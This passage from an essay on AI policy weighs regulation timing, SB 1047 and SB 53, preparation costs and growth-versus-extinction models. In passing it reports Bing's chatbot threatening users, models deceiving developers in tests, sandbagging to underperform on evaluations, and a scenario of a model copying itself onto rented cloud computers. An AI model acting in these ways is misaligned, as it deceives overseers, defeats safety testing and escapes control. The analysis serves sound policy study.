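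Tan suggests requiring a developer to deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, or guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. In the example above, the deposit would have to be $200 trillion to solve the problem, and nobody has that much. A $10 trillion deposit would raise the threshold for deployment from $1.1 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Sharing the prize would solve the problem if the loser received about 48% of it. Inspections would calm the rivals while both were far from success, but near the end they could panic the one that was behind into deploying first. If this is roughly right, countries need to make such agreements before the evidence of danger is conclusive, because by then one of them may be about to win.

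### How long the wait would be

The International AI Safety Report notes that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into practice, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures part of this improvement by the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

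| Delay | Growth if the time horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 100 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 1,000 times |

Even if Decker is right that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone within three years, a government that waited that long would then be making rules for very different systems. Over three years, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about six months of full-time work at the older rate, or about 13 years at the recent rate.

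The second figure should not be read as a forecast, because the trend comes mostly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to other work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has dangerous abilities.

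The pace could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research.

A shorter doubling time weakens the case for waiting, because evidence about this year's models goes out of date sooner and preparation that takes a fixed number of years will be less effective by the time it is ready. But rules written early also go out of date sooner.

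### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature faced this choice in 2024 and passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, none of which AI had caused. The bill would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

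Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California who opposed the bill had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Another opponent, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also agreed with the bill's sponsor that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

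Marginal risk is worth measuring. If terrorists could already find a weapon recipe with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it adds little danger, and a rule for chatbots would prevent little harm. The break-even formula also uses marginal risk, because an AI policy can't remove dangers that would exist without AI. This doesn't imply that a government must know the marginal risk before it acts. Whether it should wait depends on the cost of the policy and how well acting later would work.

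The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, a requirement that option value would also support. They proposed that researchers classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and plan which policy suits which circumstances.

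Casper and colleagues reply that these milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them, so politicians could use them as an excuse for endless delay. They also object that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI companies, including Meta. A general notice about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. Such ties are a reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

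Their more important objection is that the evidence is biased before anyone collects it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Companies that record dangers may regret it because plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the documents, so legal advisers warn engineers to be careful about what they put in writing. A government that waits for proof of danger but doesn't require companies to keep records therefore gives them a reason not to look for it.

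In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the related worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed AI rules or requests for information from US agencies. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The finding is reassuring about public comments, but the study doesn't cover private lobbying or research that companies choose not to publish.

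### Evidence before harm

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise California on AI, and Bommasani became one of the lead writers of their report. Bommasani and colleagues say that evidence should include modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. They argue that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They still recommend focusing on marginal risk.

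The evidence changed in the nine months between the veto and the report. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers also found more cases of models deceiving their developers in tests.

Opponents of the bill could say that waiting worked, since the state learned a good deal and no disaster occurred in the meantime. Supporters could answer that the new evidence came mostly from companies that published it voluntarily, and that California had no power to demand the rest. Each side is right about a different part of the bill. Waiting helped the state learn which models are dangerous, but a duty to report test results would have been useful throughout.

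Bengio and colleagues, discussing the evidence dilemma, warn that a hasty rule may be ineffective and then become entrenched. Several laws, for instance, cover models whose training used more than a threshold amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers questions, which such a threshold doesn't measure. A legislature can lessen the dilemma by letting a regulator revise the threshold, but companies can then lobby against revisions every year.

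### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. They invite readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from the letter by Lofgren and others, who objected to a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

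The quotations sound alike, but there was much stronger evidence of harm from smoking in 1965 than of mass casualties from AI in 2024. By 1965 smoking had already killed a great many people. Studies had linked it to lung cancer since the early 1950s, a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and the US Surgeon General had confirmed the link to cancer in 1964. The doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. In 2024 nobody could point to a mass-casualty event caused by AI, so Lofgren's description of the risk as hypothetical was accurate.

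The oil industry is a closer comparison because most of the damage from climate change was still to come. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming, and 63–83% of their projections proved accurate, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. These scientists could rely on well-tested physics and measurements of rising carbon dioxide. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how AI systems might escape human control, so honest scientists can disagree about AI much more than they could about warming.

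The companies also behave differently. Tobacco executives denied a danger that their own researchers had confirmed, whereas the heads of several AI companies publicly warn of catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues, who use both industries as case studies, say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

The comparison is still useful as a warning about secrecy. In all three industries, companies knew more about the risks of their products than governments did, and stood to lose money if the public learned everything. It also shows people who want to regulate early that a weak rule can delay a better one by decades. The first US rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required one mild sentence on each packet, and weak federal rules overrode stronger efforts by the states.

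### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose resolving the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because process rules reduce that ignorance.

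They list 15 goals, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and documented procedures for shutting a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, also calls for the leading developers to report in ways that generate evidence.

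This proposal has a lot in common with the position it criticises. Bommasani and colleagues objected to highly committal policy based on thin evidence, and hardly anyone would call a duty to report incidents highly committal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about trust. People who fear delay want the duty written into law, while those who fear excessive regulation expect each report to become an argument for another rule. Casper and colleagues answer that if reports persuade voters to accept stricter rules, democracy is working as it should. That is a good answer provided the reports are accurate and people can interpret them.

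METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that is. The outside evaluators had unusual access to the company and could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it might help competitors. METR was at least free to disclose the removal. Even the evaluators, who had seen the evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A law could require companies to show the full version to a government agency, as Casper and colleagues suggest, but the agency would need staff who could understand it.

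Evidence also has no effect if nobody acts on it. The Surgeon General's report did not lead to strong warnings on cigarettes, and NASA launched Challenger despite years of reports about its seals. Unless everyone has agreed in advance what evidence would be enough, someone can ask for more after every report.

### Commitments with a trigger

If-then commitments are agreements of that kind. A developer promises that if tests show a model has some dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, it will apply specified safeguards or stop until it can. According to Bengio and colleagues, in 2025 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage such risks. Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under a commitment like this, without waiting for proof of the danger, because its tests could not rule it out.

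A trigger lets a government or company wait for evidence without starting from nothing when it arrives. In the earlier example, suppose that spending 1 now pays for tests and a detailed plan, so that late preparation still halves the loss. If the tests always detect a real danger, the expected total is 1 + 10% × 510 = 52, compared with 60 for preparing immediately. If they miss a real danger with probability m, the total becomes 52 + 49m, so preparing immediately is better if the tests miss more than about one danger in six. If the tests also raised false alarms in a fifth of the cases where AI is safe, preparing immediately would be better if they missed more than about one danger in eight.

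Tests of AI may well miss that many. Models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, a behavior researchers call sandbagging, and good test results often fail to predict how a model behaves with real users. Harder tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that if METR wanted two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks for comparison with AI, it would need more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time, which could easily cost more than $1 million. If the recent trend continued, a company that tested only every six months would find that models' time horizon had tripled since the last test, and that one might have passed the danger level months before.

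The promised response can fail even if the test works. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' commitments cover different risks, with different thresholds and actions, and that there is little evidence of how well they work in practice. Outsiders have no established procedure for checking a company's decision that a risk is acceptable. The response can also fail because nobody has invented the safeguard that the company promised to apply once a threshold was crossed.

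Most of these commitments are voluntary, so companies can weaken them when they become inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework, stating that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is the behaviour Tan's model predicts. A law that applied the same triggers to every developer in a country would stop them from using domestic competitors as an excuse, but they could still point to rivals abroad.

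## What preparation costs and what it buys

A commitment to respond when an AI model crosses a set threshold works only if someone is able to respond. Governments and companies have to pay for that ability before they know whether they will need it. People who favour preparation argue that it costs little compared with the damage a catastrophe would do to an unprepared society.

### The cheap-preparation argument

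In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They accept that this may never happen, but they compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door. They write that much of the preparation they recommend would cost little if it proves unnecessary and be enormously worthwhile if it proves necessary. One example is the if-then commitment, which requires only designing and running the tests unless a model fails one.

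The preparation MacAskill and Moorhouse propose goes well beyond safety tests. Governments could clear civil servants in sensitive jobs to use the best AI models, or decide now what an AI should do if a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. They could also amend rules that might slow their response to an emergency, which takes almost no effort in a quiet year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency had to give at least 15 days' public notice of the meeting. MacAskill and Moorhouse also name work that can wait. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, for instance, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value.

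*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), examines the same argument, which it calls "the asymmetry of costs". If AI that can do most economically valuable work arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s has only hired experts and set up testing laboratories earlier than it needed to.

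The RAND report also sets out the case against precaution. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules favour rich companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the asymmetry can justify almost any level of spending, because supporters of each further measure can always point to a possible catastrophe.

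The break-even formula shows why this warning is correct. Comparing a measure's cost with the size of the loss leaves out how much of the risk the measure removes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $100 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $1 trillion, and a $2 billion testing laboratory would prevent half of it. The first laboratory is worth $500 billion. A second one, working independently, would prevent half of what remained and be worth $250 billion. The ninth would be worth slightly less than its $2 billion cost, and the tenth about half its cost. A government that built all ten would spend $20 billion and prevent $999 billion of expected loss, so the programme as a whole would look very worthwhile even though each of the last two laboratories cost more than it was worth. Anyone who uses the asymmetry to defend a new measure should therefore say how much risk the measure would remove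 beyond what existing ones already do.

### Safety spending and AI investment

Estimates of what the world spends on AI safety are poor. On the EA Crux Project, an online wiki, *Safety Spending at Scale* gives $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, while *Safety Research & Resources* gives $250 million to $400 million and lists company spending as undisclosed. Much depends on what counts as safety spending. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the cost could be counted as safety or as product development.

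Investment in AI is far larger and easier to measure. In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) put this year's worldwide total above $1 trillion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists four companies' own forecasts of their 2026 capital spending: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The four companies' total is nearly three times what it was two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend as much in about 13 hours as the wiki's highest estimate of a year's safety budget.

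Capital spending is an imperfect measure, as Goldman Sachs points out, because it includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out private companies and most of Asia. But no plausible correction would close a gap this wide.

The ratio shows that the AI industry could afford to spend much more on safety. A safety budget of $10 billion a year would add only about 1% to the world's AI investment, yet it would be at least eight times the wiki's highest figure and a tenth of the $100 billion that Jones thought easy to justify. Finding enough qualified people would be harder than finding the money. But the ratio alone doesn't prove Growiec and Prettner right that the world spends too little on safety. People rightly spend far less on locks than on houses, because a second lock adds little.

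Governments spend little on AI compared with private investors. The United States awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants for all purposes between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. For the government institutes that test AI models, the EA Crux Project lists $10 million for the American one and $100 million for the British one, though these figures are rough and date from the institutes' first years. A response team of 100 specialists who plan for AI emergencies and run exercises would cost a similar amount, $30 million a year at $300,000 per specialist.

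### What three states require

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. As the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) describes it, the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those that also earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report on each new model before releasing it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

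The state expected to pay very little for this. California's justice department asked for $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate seems to predate an amendment that sent incident reports to the state's emergency office instead. Officials estimated only the state's costs, so any figure for developers is a guess. If five large developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, they and the justice department would together spend $27 million a year.

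Encode (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told legislators that the benefits of avoiding catastrophic harm greatly outweigh the bill's cost. Whether this asymmetry argument succeeds depends on the size of the harm. To justify $27 million a year by preventing a $1 billion disaster, the law would have to reduce the disaster's annual probability by 2.7 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from a reporting requirement. For a $100 trillion loss, a reduction of about 1 in 4 million would be enough.

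SB 53 is cheap partly because it requires little. Its supporters told the legislature that the requirements were minimal compared with what the companies were already doing voluntarily. If so, the law adds hardly any cost but also, at first, hardly any safety. Its benefit comes later, when a company under pressure wants to drop a promise and can't do so quietly. The vetoed bill would have required more. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it included yearly independent audits and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 requires no audits and limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is what Google spends on capital projects about every two and a half minutes.

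New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, restores the independent audit that California dropped. Large developers will need one every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that has written a safety plan for California can probably reuse most of it in the other two states, so the audits are likely to be the main new expense. Their price will depend on what the auditors do. Checking that a company followed its own documents takes accountants and lawyers a few weeks,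 whereas repeating its safety tests requires rare specialists and access to the models.

A regulator with real powers would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure that would create a state AI safety commission to certify companies' plans, investigate them and, in limited circumstances, delay more capable systems. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would pay through fees, including up to 0.5% of their California revenue each year. The office added that companies might change where they do research or invest, which would affect tax revenue by an amount it could not estimate. A single large company's departure could easily cost California more than the commission's budget.

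An analysis for the California Legislature estimated that a proposed programme of AI specialists in the justice department would cost $3.8 million, rising to $7 million a year. Another analysis for the legislature examined a bill that would require state agencies to assign people to oversee their AI systems. The technology department would need only $1.5 million a year, but the total for all the agencies might reach tens of millions.

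| Measure | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Enforcing SB 53 in California's justice department | $2 million |
| AI specialists in the same department (proposed) | $7 million |
| Human oversight of California's own AI systems (proposed) | Perhaps tens of millions |
| A California AI safety commission (proposed) | Tens of millions |
| AI safety research worldwide | $250 million to $1.25 billion |
| Capital spending by four technology companies | $720–740 billion |

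All the Californian measures together would probably cost less than $200 million a year, so the premise that preparation is cheap holds for the measures whose cost is known. This estimate doesn't measure whether they would achieve anything.

### Planning by capability

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by listing possible disasters, ranking them by likelihood and damage, and starting at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this method fails for AI because experts disagree enormously about when advanced AI will arrive, new abilities can appear abruptly, and nobody can predict how the systems will fail.

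They give the example of Britain, whose National Security Risk Assessment, they say, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Both limits keep the list manageable, but neither suits the largest dangers. An event with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing all 69 million people in Britain has an expected toll of 690 deaths a year, over 40% of the number who die on the country's roads. The time limit is the bigger problem for AI. Even the superforecasters' low estimate, a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is above the likelihood limit. But if a danger enters the assessment only two years before it arrives, and the government needs three years to train a response team, the team will be ready a year too late.

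Britain has also prepared hard for the wrong kind of pandemic. Pandemic influenza was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19.

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from what a government must be able to do. Imagine that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down. The method has three steps:

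1. Collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations.
2. Rate every government capability against every scenario. Raters decide whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it, and then score its effectiveness and side effects.
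3. Choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing much harm, and another favours those that matter in the very worst cases.

Deliberately varying the scenarios guards against a planner's preoccupations. The US emergency agency FEMA once used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so its list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

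In a small trial, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that a government would have to build all but one of the 13 in advance. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, which suggests that people who disagree about the risks could still agree on where to begin. One exception was the rule that counts only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which ranked the power to halt a system's deployment first and mobilising institutions close to the bottom.

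The team calls these results tentative. The researchers did the ratings themselves, and no capability had more than two. The method still depends partly on judgements of likelihood. If planners weight every scenario equally, a set with five scenarios about rogue AI and one about fraud will tilt preparation towards rogue AI. The method also doesn't cover prices or when to start. Its most practical result is two cheap first steps: naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and checking that officials know whom to call at AI companies and in allied governments.

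### Evidence from natural disasters

The evidence on preparation for floods and storms is much better, because they happen often and in many places. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2019) estimated that each dollar of US federal grants for preparation such as raising houses and buying out owners on flood plains saves $6 in later losses. The estimate was $7 for river floods and $3 for earthquakes. Adopting modern building codes saved an estimated $11 per dollar.

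Engineers calculated these savings by modelling the damage to buildings with and without the improvements, which they could do because they know roughly how often rivers flood and how walls fail. The grants also went mostly to projects that had already passed a cost-benefit test, so $6 is the return on selected projects, not on preparation in general. Nobody can run the same calculation for AI, and it would be a mistake to apply this ratio to it.

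A study of American voters applies better to AI. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared county results in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief, but not where it had paid for preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. That estimate is less certain than the finding about voters, because governments don't hand out preparedness money at random. Counties often receive it after an unusually bad year, and the following years would probably have been milder anyway.

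If voters reward politicians for responding to disasters but not for preventing them, politicians will do too little prevention. This is a reason to expect governments to underspend on worthwhile preparation for AI, but it isn't evidence that any particular AI programme is worthwhile.

### The year-2000 repairs

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

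In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had started late and spent far less, and they too had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that programmers found real faults in banks, power companies and government departments, and that countries which did little benefited from software that others had already corrected. Some faults still got through, including one in a Sheffield hospital computer that went unnoticed for months. It miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

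Both sides can be right about different machines. Suppose checking a system in advance costs $10,000, and 5% of unchecked systems will fail. The expected cost of waiting is $2,500 if a failure costs $50,000 to fix, as it might for an office payroll, and $500,000 if a failure costs $10 million, as it might at a power station. The sensible policy was to check the power stations and leave most payrolls unchecked. People who wanted to be safe, or to avoid lawsuits, often checked everything.

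The year-2000 fault was easier to prepare for than AI in important ways. Everyone knew the date, the cause and the cure, and programmers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Even so, historians and economists disagree about how much of the $100 billion was well spent.

### Success and waste look alike

When preparation works, no disaster happens, and taxpayers wonder what they paid for. Supporters of preparation often complain about this, with good reason. But there is also no disaster when the preparation is useless and the danger was small, so people can use the same complaint to defend bad programmes as well as good ones.

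Ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether a programme to prevent one works. Suppose the annual risk is 1%, and the programme either halves it or does nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95.1% if the programme works and 90.4% if it doesn't. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after those ten years, be 51% confident that it works. The record therefore gives almost no support to an official who credits the programme or a critic who calls the money wasted.

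Tests can give better evidence of whether a programme works than the absence of disaster can. An auditor could hide known faults in a set of models and count how many a testing institute finds. A government could stage an AI model's escape onto rented computers, without warning the people on duty, and time how long the cloud company takes to shut the machines off. If the institute finds only three of 20 faults, or the company takes four days, the programme is failing, even if no disaster has happened. These tests can't measure how much the risk of extinction has fallen, but they can expose a programme that would certainly not help. A legislature could make further funding depend on the results.

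### How cheap measures fail

Preparation can include too much of the same thing, as with the ten laboratories at the start of this section, or it can leave a gap. Mengesha and colleagues found that in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a response would fail if any one were missing. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently, the response would work only 28% of the time. At 99% each, it would work 89% of the time. A government that paid for only 11 of the 12 would get no benefit from them in those scenarios.

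Incident reports cost little, but they reduce the danger only if the office that receives them can understand them and has the power to act. The cost of reporting should therefore include the cost of that office, and perhaps of new legal powers, which weakens the claim that preparation is cheap.

Preparation can also make people careless. In a report quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, Bommasani and colleagues caution that readers may mistake pre-release test results for assurances of safety. Suppose a company normally releases only models with a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a new test catches half of the dangerous ones. The risk per release falls to 0.5%. But if the company trusts the test so much that it starts releasing models that had a 3% chance before testing, the risk rises to 1.5%, higher than it was without the test.

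Some measures that their supporters call preparation might increase the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that improving AI's algorithms faster now could leave less room for a sudden leap later and give society longer to adapt. People who want more time before powerful AI arrives would call that reckless. Low cost is not a good reason to adopt a measure when informed people disagree about whether it helps or harms.

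### Measures that are useful anyway

The objections are weakest against measures with everyday benefits. If a measure brings ordinary benefits worth B, whatever happens with AI, the break-even probability becomes

p* = (C − B) / (r × L).

The $10 billion programme from the first section, which removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, breaks even if the probability of that loss is 0.1%. If the programme also brought $9 billion of ordinary benefits, it would break even at 0.01%. If those benefits reached $10 billion, it would pay for itself even with no catastrophe to prevent, so the decision to start it would not depend on p(doom).

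Sarma and colleagues recommend such measures for the same reason. Whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, they want governments to have deep technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems and track trends in their abilities, and forums for international coordination. Officials who understand AI also buy it more wisely for hospitals and tax offices. Protecting a model against theft keeps it from terrorists and protects the company's trade secrets. Reports of AI incidents help engineers fix ordinary faults, and a hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer during any power cut. The RAND report adds unemployment insurance and retraining schemes. A government can wait for job losses before it spends most of the money, but it needs years to pass the laws and set up the offices.

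Other capabilities would be useful only in the worst cases. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, these were all powers to contain AI by cutting off its computers, the models themselves, their deployment or the infrastructure they run on. They have few everyday benefits, so the case for them depends on the probability of disaster. They may be cheap, but a government could misuse the power to switch off a country's cloud computing, for instance against its opponents. Requiring a judge's approval within a day or two would be a small burden and would make abuse harder.

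Governments are short of time as well as money. Sarma and colleagues note that some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI one to four years from early 2026, and that much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready by then. A government that takes this seriously should begin with what it can finish quickly. It can decide within a week which agency would be in charge in an AI emergency and run a first exercise within months, while a laboratory able to test the most advanced models independently may take years to staff.

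## What slowing or stopping AI costs

A government loses almost nothing by naming a lead agency, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Slowing or stopping AI does more harm, because people lose whatever AI would have given them in the meantime. People would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and developers who ignored the limits would go on building. Anyone who says that holding AI back has no downside wrongly assumes that the world would otherwise stay as it is.

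### What people would lose

Slower growth is the easiest loss to estimate. If AI would raise the world economy's growth from 3% to 4% a year, a one-year delay would leave output about 1% lower in every later year, or more than $1 trillion a year at the economy's current size. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, the loss would be nearly 8%. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The loss would be smaller if people could still use existing models, since most businesses are far from making full use of them.

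Delaying new medical treatments could matter more. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day. If AI could prevent a tenth of them, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. The number would be lower if clinical trials, rather than a shortage of ideas, hold back new treatments.

Restricting AI can also give less careful rivals an advantage. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Americans would then have given up their lead and gained little safety, unless researchers used the time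 well.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the limits, and an agency that decides who may train an AI has a great deal of power. The newsletter Stratechery, quoted by Reece (2026), called a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence so off-putting that its author would rather "roll the dice". "Surviving isn't everything", it added, because living freely counts for a lot too. No estimate of lives or dollars includes this loss of freedom. But people who would rather survive under regulation would have to face the same risk as the author. Unrestricted AI could also help a government or company seize power, and Scher and colleagues think their proposed treaty carries less risk of authoritarian rule than the present course.

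### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses two models to examine how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The figures here come from the working-paper version (Jones, 2023).

In the simpler model, people choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year is worth the risk as long as

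δ × v < g.

For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should run the AI. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should never start.

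People who do start running the AI should eventually stop, because v rises as they get richer and have more to lose. How soon depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. If θ is 1 and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If θ is 2 instead, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

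The other model has a single decision. Society can refuse AI for ever, with 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year, or accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for faster growth and perhaps longer lives. Let U₀ be total welfare without AI and U₁ total welfare with it if everyone survives. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − U₀/U₁.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
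|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

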